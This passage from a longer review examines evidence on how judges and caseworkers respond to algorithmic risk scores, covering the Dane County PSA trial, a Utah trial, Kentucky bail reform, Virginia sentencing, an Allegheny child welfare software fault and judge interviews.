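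The paper recommends that tools tell users when a suggestion is nearly a copy. It also describes a planned study in which UK judges and law clerks would think aloud while writing for ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes without it. The researchers want to find out whether people can tell a copied passage from a real analogy. The paper has no results from users yet. The proposed surveys would cover how easy the drafting was and how well the text fits the court's style, so the study would not show whether the tool leads judges to better decisions.

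## A randomized trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

To find out whether a tool improves judges' decisions, researchers have to vary which cases it appears in and compare the results in a working court. Researchers did this with the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that, to their knowledge, the trial was the first real-world randomized test of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

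### How the trial worked

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides at a short first hearing whether to release the person on a signature bond or require cash bail. For the trial, a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence which group a case entered, because only the clerk knew the pending numbers. The two groups of defendants had similar recorded characteristics, as would be expected from truly random assignment.

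In the even-numbered cases, the judge received a printout with the risk scores, the defendant's age and criminal history, and a recommendation from the county's decision-making framework. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defense lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. Unlike the online participants in Green and Chen's experiments, the judge could therefore have information that the PSA did not use.

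The court assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The main published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing. That is around 40% of the cases in the trial, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The judge saw the PSA for 948 of these people and not for the other 943. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues still used the interim data in the paper's final version (2025), and they describe the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final analysis.

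### The judge agreed with the PSA slightly more often

Staff calculated the PSA for every case, so the researchers could compare the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations even when the judge had not seen them.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the PSA | Cases with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
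| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the judge did not see the PSA, and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the rise at 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the PSA, so a court that knew only the 75.5% could overestimate how much its judge relied on the tool.

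The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the PSA and 52% with it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the PSA and 11% with it. These shifts roughly canceled out, so the PSA seems to have had a small effect on which defendants received cash bail and almost no effect on the total number.

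### Why randomization helps with selective labels

More agreement with the PSA is an improvement only if the PSA was right in the cases where the judge changed course. The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or is arrested again. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who, on a signature bond, would have come to court and not been arrested again.

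The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This problem is known as selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the trial paper, D'Amour (2025) explains that the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve.

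With randomization, we can find the difference in the number of false positives between the groups, but not the number in either group. Let q be the share of defendants who would be arrested again if released on a signature bond. Let FN and FP be false negatives and false positives as shares of all cases, and let D = 1 mean that the judge imposes cash bail.

Defendants who would have a new arrest either receive a signature bond, and are then false negatives, or receive cash bail. The share who would have a new arrest and receive cash bail is therefore q − FN. Everyone else who receives cash bail is a false positive, so:

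FP = P(D = 1) − (q − FN) = P(D = 1) + FN − q

Nobody knows q. But because the court assigned cases to the groups effectively at random, q is the same in both, apart from chance. It therefore drops out when one group is subtracted from the other:

change in FP = change in P(D = 1) + change in FN

(One line of the 2025 article gives an equivalent equation with the sign reversed, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

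In Imai and colleagues' data, 25.2% of defendants received cash bail without the PSA, and 22.4% received a signature bond and then had a new arrest (false negatives). With the PSA, these figures were 25.6% and 21.3%. Cash bail rose by 0.4 points and false negatives fell by 1.1 points, so false positives fell by 0.7 points.

The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that the PSA affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision, which might not hold if the judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant became more careful. The second is that the PSA in one case does not affect decisions in other cases, which is harder to guarantee when the same judge handles both groups.

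### No clear change in mistakes

The same arithmetic gives the change in mistakes for each of the three outcomes the PSA predicts. The figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means fewer mistakes with the PSA.

| Outcome | False negatives | False positives | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| New arrest | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| New violent arrest | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

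These changes are small and go in different directions. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and used updated data, in which 18% of people missed court, compared with 29% in the earlier version. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total, for any of the three outcomes.

The researchers call their estimates relatively precise, but the interim data could easily have missed a modest benefit. On the raw counts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in all mistakes about new arrests runs from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 5.5. If the PSA only ever moved the judge toward its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. If every change had been correct, mistakes would have fallen by 5.6 points, which is within that interval. Adjusting for the defendants' characteristics should narrow the interval somewhat.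 The results are evidence against a large benefit or a large harm, but they don't show that the PSA made no difference.

The PSA may also have been of little use to the judge in predicting missed court dates, since Griffin and colleagues found that its failure-to-appear scores were weakly related to whether defendants in Dane County came to court.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the PSA affected men and women differently. Among women, 21% received cash bail without the PSA and 16% with it. Among men, the shares were 26% and 28%. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

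### The PSA and a language model on their own

The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers had its recommendation for every case, so they could work out a range for how its mistakes would have compared with the judge's. The comparison depends only on the cases where the two disagreed, and it gives a range because the outcome on a signature bond is unknown in some of those cases.

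Of the 943 people in the group without the PSA, the judge released 195 on a signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail. The court knows whether these people were arrested again. Suppose that 60 of them were. Following the PSA would then have meant unnecessary cash bail for the other 135. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, so following the PSA would have spared anywhere from 0 to 89 of them unnecessary bail. It would therefore have produced between 46 and 135 more false positives than the judge's decisions did. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this reasoning, which combines both groups of cases to narrow the range.

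The researchers found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, particularly among non-white defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. If unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court, the judge's decisions were better than the PSA's. For new violent arrests, the judge's decisions were better if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a violent crime. The PSA's decisions were not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

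This comparison uses the county's recommendations, and the scores might do better with a different cut-off. The framework recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, so its extra false positives are not surprising. The choice of outcome also matters, because only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. If cash bail is correct only for people who would have had one, almost any use of it counts as a mistake, and the harsher decision-maker will usually look worse.

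Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule about when to show the judge the PSA. The best rule they found for new arrests was to show it only when both six-point scores were relatively high and the violence flag was present. This rule would have reduced mistakes by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

They then gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. In the prompt, they described the risk of unnecessary incarceration as well as the risks of release, and asked for a decision followed by a detailed explanation. Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, in every group of defendants the researchers examined. It made more mistakes overall, though the difference in false negatives was again generally not significant.

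Llama 3 is now an old model, and its input didn't include the police affidavit or anything from the lawyers. No judge saw its answers, so the comparison can't show whether a language model's advice would improve a judge's decisions, or whether the written explanation would help the judge notice a bad recommendation.

### One judge, with and without the PSA

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the study. That judge saw the PSA in about half of the cases, whereas a court that adopts it would normally show it in every case. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might largely ignore the PSA if it is available for only half of them.

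The judge might also learn from the PSA and apply the lessons in cases without it, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done. After seeing several hundred printouts, a judge would have a good idea of how a pending charge or a missed court date affects the PSA's scores. If this happened in Dane County, the PSA improved decisions in both groups, and comparing the groups would understate its benefit.

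Raji and Liu describe how often a judge gives way to the tool with a simple formula:

J = b + a × s

Here J is the chance that the judge follows the recommendation after initially leaning the other way, and s is the share of past cases in which the judge saw the tool. The judge's starting willingness to follow the recommendation is b, and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the PSA in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% with it, so J was about 0.19. One combination that fits is b = 0.05, a = 0.28 and s = 0.5. With these values of b and a, if the judge had seen the PSA in every case, J would have been 0.33, and agreement would have risen by about 10 percentage points instead of 5.6.

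The error can also go the other way. In another of their models, a judge has a limited capacity to act on warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more common:

J = b − a × h

Here h is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction, and a is how quickly willingness falls. If a recommendation of cash bail counts as such a prediction, h was about 0.18 in the trial and would have been about 0.36 if the judge had always seen the PSA. Values of b = 0.25 and a = 0.35 also fit the trial's result, but they imply agreement would have risen by only about 4 points with full use. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no judge who always saw the PSA and none who never did.

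In their remaining model, judges lose trust in a tool as they see it make mistakes. This model fits bail hearings less well because a judge rarely learns how one defendant behaved before deciding the next case.

To see how much such effects might matter, Raji and Liu reassigned the trial's cases to two or three imaginary judges and simulated their decisions under each model. In the simulation of exposure, the estimated effect on decisions was largest when one judge always saw the PSA and another never did. Changing the pattern of exposure altered the estimate up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women, so any estimate for them is unstable.

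Raji and Liu assume in their simulation that judges behave in these ways, so it can't show that the Dane County judge did. They also had to treat the judge's actual decisions as the ones the judge would have made without the PSA, although the PSA may have influenced some of them. They present the simulation as an illustration.

Imai and colleagues tested whether providing the PSA in earlier cases affected later decisions and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not detect this kind of influence. It checks whether the order of cases with and without the PSA matters, but the judge sees the PSA about half of the time in any order. After enough cases, the judge's willingness to follow it would settle at one level, and the order would no longer make a difference.

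A trial with many judges could address the problem. Raji and Liu suggest randomizing the share of cases in which each judge sees the tool, as well as the cases themselves. Some judges could see it every time, some half the time, and some never.

Such a trial could also give judges different parts of the printout. In Dane County, the judge received the scores, the recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record together. If the record summary alone caused the 5.6-point rise, a clerk could produce the same effect by writing the summary without a risk score.

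### A larger trial in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The trial randomized defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested again stayed in the same group. The judges made their first decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers. They had the charges, the police affidavit and any criminal history they chose to look up online, and for half of the defendants they also had the PSA.

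In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judge. In Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA.

| Share of all cases | Dane County, without the PSA | Dane County, with the PSA | Utah, without the PSA | Utah, with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Released without cash bail, then a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

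The PSA raised agreement by about 6 points in both places, but in Utah this made the judges noticeably more lenient. The percentage of cases in which they required cash bail even though the PSA recommended release fell from 52.7% to 46.1%. The same tool can therefore lead to more releases in one court but not in another, depending on how the judges decide without it.

The formula used for Dane County gives a more favorable result in Utah. Cash bail fell by 5.3 percentage points and false negatives rose by 0.8, so false positives fell by about 4.5 points. Total errors fell by about 3.6 points, well beyond what chance would explain. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages. Raji and Liu's concern about judges who work both with and without the tool also applies here.

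In Utah, about five fewer people faced unnecessary cash bail with the PSA for every additional person who was released and then arrested again. Anyone who considers such an arrest more than about five times as bad as unnecessary bail would prefer the judges' decisions without the PSA.

Even this comparison does not show whether cash bail prevents any new arrests. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without cash bail, so a high score does not show that bail would change the outcome. Imai and colleagues therefore divide defendants into four groups by what would happen with and without bail: those who would not be arrested again in either case, those who would be arrested again only without bail, those who would be arrested again in both cases, and those who would be arrested again only with bail. They propose "triage scores", which account for what would happen under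 each decision. To estimate these scores, researchers must assume that they know everything that influenced the judge's decision. That assumption is more plausible in Utah, where they obtained the files the judges saw, than in Dane County, where the lawyers spoke at the hearing.

Cash bail does not always mean detention, because some people pay it and go home. In Dane County, 53 of the 238 people who received cash bail without the PSA were arrested again during the follow-up period. The trial's measure counts cash bail as the right decision for any of the 53 who would also have been arrested again on a signature bond, even though the bail did not prevent the arrest.

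## Court and agency records after scores were introduced

Most courts that adopt a risk tool never run a randomized trial. They start using it on a certain date, and researchers later look for its effects in the records. These records can cover many judges over several years, whereas the Dane County trial had one judge. But nobody assigned the scores at random, so researchers have to find a comparison group afterwards.

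### How researchers find a comparison group

The simplest method compares decisions before and after the tool arrived. If judges released 30% of defendants before and 45% after, the tool may explain the rise, but so might a new law, a full jail or a change in whom the police arrest. Researchers can rule out some of these causes by also following cases that the tool did not affect:

effect = change among affected cases − change among unaffected cases

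If the release rate rose by 15 percentage points among cases affected by the tool and by 3 points among the others, the tool's estimated effect is 12 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Researchers can check whether the rates changed by similar amounts in earlier months, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

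A second method compares defendants just below and just above a cut-off. If a tool labels 13 points "moderate" and 14 points "high", defendants with those scores are nearly alike, so a sudden change in judges' decisions between them probably comes from the label. The comparison provides little evidence about defendants far from the cut-off, such as someone with three points, and it fails if something besides the label also changes at the cut-off.

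Neither method solves the problem of selective labels, but randomly assigning cases to judges can help. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 are arrested again. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 130 are arrested again. Because the two groups were alike, the 100 extra releases account for about 50 extra arrests. So about half of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain would be arrested again if released. This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge releases, and it gives no information about defendants whom both would detain.

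Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency this way in a 2018 study of bail, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In the researchers' simulations, an algorithm that decided alone could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. But courts have only used such tools to advise judges, and the gains from advice have been much smaller.

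### Bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the courts phones a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail. The judge hears about the defendant and the alleged offense and sets bail in a few minutes. In early 2011, the officer could also mention a risk level from a checklist, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

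In June 2011, a state law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider each defendant's risk level. It also recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislators were asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges already did, the legislators would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

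Judges changed their decisions much less than the law recommended, and much of the change did not last. Law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study, reported by The Intercept (2020), that releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

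Even the early rise may not have kept many people out of jail. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state. This is compatible with Stevenson's figure, because if a judge no longer demands $200 from a man who would have paid it the same day, releases without money bail go up but the number of people in jail stays the same.

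### Predictions and recommendations

Risk levels such as "moderate risk" are predictions, while "release without money bail" is a recommendation. As with the PSA, officials choose which recommendation goes with each risk level. Courts usually introduce both together, as Dane County did, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, the risk levels were already available when the recommendations were introduced. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this timing to separate their effects, with data on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

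A judge who already knows that a defendant is at moderate risk learns nothing more about him from the recommendation automatically attached to that level, so if recommendations only inform judges, adding them should have changed nothing. Albright suggests instead that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, because she can share the blame with the people who wrote the recommendation.

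In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when:

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

Misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date after release without money bail, and detention means staying in jail because the judge demanded money. Either can damage the judge's reputation. Suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of detention if the judge demands money, and his misconduct would damage her reputation five times as much as his detention. She then demands money if she puts the chance of misconduct above 0.5 / 5, or 10%. If a recommendation halves the damage from misconduct, the cut-off rises to 20%. If she puts his chance of misconduct at 15%, she now releases him without money bail, although her opinion of his risk has not changed.

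Albright found that the recommendations changed decisions. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases released without money bail started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation.

The comparison at the cut-off gave a smaller rise in percentage points. After the law, defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk were 12.7 points more likely to be free of money bail than those just above it. The two groups differed in their risk labels as well as in the recommendation, and about 60% of those just above the line had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 40% of those just below it. The differences in labels and convictions also existed before the law, when the gap in bail decisions was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation.

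The law also made judges consider the risk levels, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time. To allow for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in decisions there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges always responded in the same way when they heard the levels, they heard them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). With this correction, the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. Just above the line where the recommendation changes, 16% of defendants avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

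The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. But the two methods rely on different assumptions, and both show a substantial effect.

It is less certain that fear of blame was the cause. Kentucky's risk levels came with no probabilities, so the legislators' recommendation might have informed judges by suggesting that moderate-risk defendants rarely miss court. But this doesn't explain well why releases without money bail also rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%, for people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could already see that their risk was low. Still, judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy, not because they feared blame.

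Albright also describes a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement by David Hausman, who found that releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. The agency changed its predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

Albright measured what judges decided, not whether defendants later missed court or were arrested again, so the results don't show whether the decisions improved. If judges had been too strict because they feared criticism, the recommendation may have helped by protecting them from it. But a bad recommendation would give them the same protection. Similarly, a label like the Default Assistant's "Satisfied" might make an attorney more comfortable approving a filing without making her any surer that it is sound.

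### Different responses to the same recommendation

In slides from an earlier version of the research, Albright compared how often Black and white defendants avoided money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendations and set money bail for everyone rated high risk, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have avoided it, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. In practice, 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants did, a gap of 9.3 points. Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

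Part of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded 3.8 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges from criticism less in some counties than in others, but calls the evidence only suggestive.

Green and Chen's online participants also responded differently to scores for Black and white defendants, so the Kentucky records are some evidence that the experimental result holds in courts.

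### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied the tool in a 2024 paper and found, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, that judges often overrode its recommendations and that its influence on sentences declined over time.

A defendant's age, marital status and employment helped to predict when judges would override the tool to be more lenient. Race also predicted overrides, but these led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group.

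Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The legislature might have welcomed that trade-off, since its main aim was to imprison fewer low-risk people.

The figure for reoffending may be too low because of selective labels. Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

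### Which judges override well

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to measure whether judges make bail decisions more accurate by overriding an algorithm. In their working paper, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

Random overrides can increase misconduct even when the number of people detained stays the same. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants and detaining the other 200. If released, 15% of the first group and 40% of the second would commit misconduct. A judge overrides the recommendation for 50 people picked at random from each group. About 20 of the 50 she releases commit misconduct, while only seven or eight of the 50 she detains would have done so. She still detains 200 people, but about 12 more people commit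 misconduct than if she had followed the algorithm.

A minority of judges beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues used details from the case reports to look for the reason. Both the better and the weaker judges used facts that were not among the algorithm's inputs, but the better judges chose more useful ones. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well.

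The study included only 62 judges. If the 90% figure describes the same group, only about six of them beat the algorithm, which is too few to show what good judges generally do. The finding still suggests a use for override records. A court could require judges to give a reason for each override and, after enough cases, check which reasons went with better results than the tool's. Kentucky's judges already had to give a reason, but one like "flight risk" leaves out the fact the judge relied on.

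Replacing all judges with the algorithm would also discard their useful overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ashesh Rambachan that used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes clearly improved on their decisions, but whether using it for every decision was better depended on how one weighed unnecessary detention against misconduct.

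### A fault in a child welfare tool

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child welfare staff wrong scores about real children, which researchers would not do deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study what people do when a tool is wrong.

Workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that searches county records and produces a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher chance that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another call about the child. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers need a supervisor's approval if they decide not to investigate.

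Because of the fault, some database searches wrongly returned zeros. The county later recalculated the scores, so the researchers could compare what the workers saw with what they should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Calls displayed as "mandatory" only because of an error | 57% |
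| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, other calls | about 30% |

The workers seem to have been good at finding high-risk calls whose scores were too low. Social workers' visits to the families also supported their choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. When the score was too high, the workers corrected for it clearly only at the top of the scale.

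The workers could have produced this pattern without noticing any error. A call about a family with a long history of abuse probably sounded more serious, and the workers could look up the correct history themselves. Someone who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the calls whose scores were too low.

As a group, the workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

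Among those same calls, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference, it is unclear why introducing the tool did. The workers may have learned from earlier scores which family histories to take seriously, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have learned from the scores they saw.

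"Wrong" in this study means that the software miscalculated the score. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child, and the study does not show how often workers noticed that. Investigating a mislabeled call was not always a mistake, since a lower score did not mean that the family needed no visit. The 57% therefore does not measure over-reliance, but it does show that in most mislabeled calls, workers did not reject the recommendation.

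De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions helped. The staff could still open the original records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff might not know how to read the records without a score. The screen did not show which facts had produced the score. If it had, someone might have noticed the false zeros, or the workers might have trusted the listed facts and stopped opening the records. Judges who use the PSA do see this information, because their report lists all nine factors.

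Maryland's sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence based on the facts of the case, and people sometimes miscalculated it, which gave researchers a similar opportunity. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges were more likely to follow mistakenly short recommendations for violent offenses and tended to discount recommendations that were too long. These judges were deciding real cases and did not reliably catch the errors, although they were using a paper guideline rather than a risk score.

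### Results from many studies together

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a 2019 meta-analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85).

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an outcome, not its probability. If 40% of people would be incarcerated without a tool, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the odds to 0.42, a probability of about 30%. The same ratio would reduce a starting rate of 10% to about 6.5%. For reoffending, a ratio of 0.85 would reduce a rate of 30% to about 27%.

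If the tools caused the falls in both incarceration and reoffending, they helped courts choose better whom to incarcerate, because a court that only released more people would expect more reoffending. But Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as low in strength. Courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider reform. Kentucky's law, for example, had about 110 sections, one of which directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. A simple comparison of jail numbers before and after such a law would attribute the effects of the other sections to the tool. Combining many studies with this fault makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

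Lawson and colleagues later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. Few of the studies were of high quality, so the review does not outweigh the differences in the Kentucky records.

### Whether frequent overrides rule out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk tools. They give three main reasons: judges often override the recommendations, the Virginia tool lost influence over time, and mistakes did not change significantly in the Dane County trial. They say this should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias, but they also call for longer studies.

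These findings are good evidence that judges don't simply hand their decisions over to the tool. They are much weaker evidence about over-reliance, which concerns only the cases where the tool's advice is wrong. Suppose 20 of a tool's 100 recommendations are wrong. One judge overrides 20 of the 100 at random, and another overrides four that she has good reason to doubt. The first judge overrides five times as many recommendations but, on average, corrects only four errors.

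| | Judge who overrides at random | Judge who overrides selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 | 16 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 84 |

Both judges accept 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so they over-rely on the tool equally, although one of them overrides it five times as often. The first judge also rejects 16 right recommendations, which shows that a judge can over-rely and under-rely on the same tool. Angelova and colleagues found that most overrides were no better than random, which suggests that many judges do both. Similarly, an agency whose staff almost never override a tool may have little over-reliance if the tool is almost always right.

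Agreement rates also don't measure how much judges relied on a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the Dane County trial followed the PSA in 70% of the cases where they received it, but the trial's counts showed that 70% was the rate of agreement in cases where judges had not received it.

The decline in the tools' average influence in Virginia and Kentucky is evidence against the idea that judges grow steadily more dependent on a tool. But a lower average doesn't show that influence fell in every type of case. Judges might stop following lenient recommendations that expose them to criticism and continue to follow harsh ones, whether or not these are right.

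The type of task is another reason why frequent overrides of bail recommendations are poor evidence about how attorneys will treat a tool that reads court files. Risk scores predict the future, while checking a debt filing involves present facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns present facts that a person could establish, such as a fault in an aircraft, while most research on people's distrust of algorithms concerns predictions. In Ziadeh and Knoche's survey, however, most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions.

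The direct evidence on wrong advice is mixed. Allegheny's workers often avoided the effects of miscalculated scores, while miscalculated recommended sentences influenced Maryland's judges. Courts could add to this evidence with little effort, because the PSA's points follow fixed rules. A clerk could recalculate old scores from the original records, find cases where a data error had changed the recommendation, and compare judges' decisions in those cases with their decisions in similar cases with correct recommendations.

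## Interviews, surveys and court rulings

Court records show how often judges depart from a risk tool, but rarely why, so researchers have asked judges and lawyers how they use such tools and what they would need in order to check them. Courts and legislators have also written rules that depend on how reviewers behave, and researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind those rules.

### How judges say they use risk scores

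In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who were handling pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts. Each court used a different risk tool. The hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and some took 30 seconds. The judges generally said they relied on the scores in some cases and set them aside in others.

Lack of time was one reason to rely on the scores. One judge said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the facts behind it to decide whether he agreed. But he also said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, which left him little chance to check those facts.

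Another judge paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle ones unhelpful. But a middle score can still be informative. If a police report has convinced a judge that a man is dangerous, a score showing average risk should lower her estimate of his risk.

Judges also set scores aside when they thought a tool weighted a factor wrongly. One described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal history. She rejected the strict conditions pretrial staff had recommended. The same judge distrusted low scores in cases with high-capacity gun magazines, because the tool did not record weapons. Esthappan later watched her detain a defendant for that reason despite his low score, after she interrupted his lawyer's argument for release.

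These two overrides differ in how much new information the judge used. The magazine was new information, although it may be better evidence of how serious the charge was than of whether the man would be arrested again. All four courts' tools already included the defendant's age and criminal record. A judge who lowers her estimate because a man is 62 may be counting his age twice, unless she has reason to think the tool gives old convictions too much weight.

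Fear of blame also influenced the judges. Those in two of the four counties faced reelection, and several worried about news coverage if a person they released hurt someone. One admitted that he sometimes used a score to justify a release that the victim opposed. In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges typically began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they said they were doing so "despite" the score and gave a brief reason.

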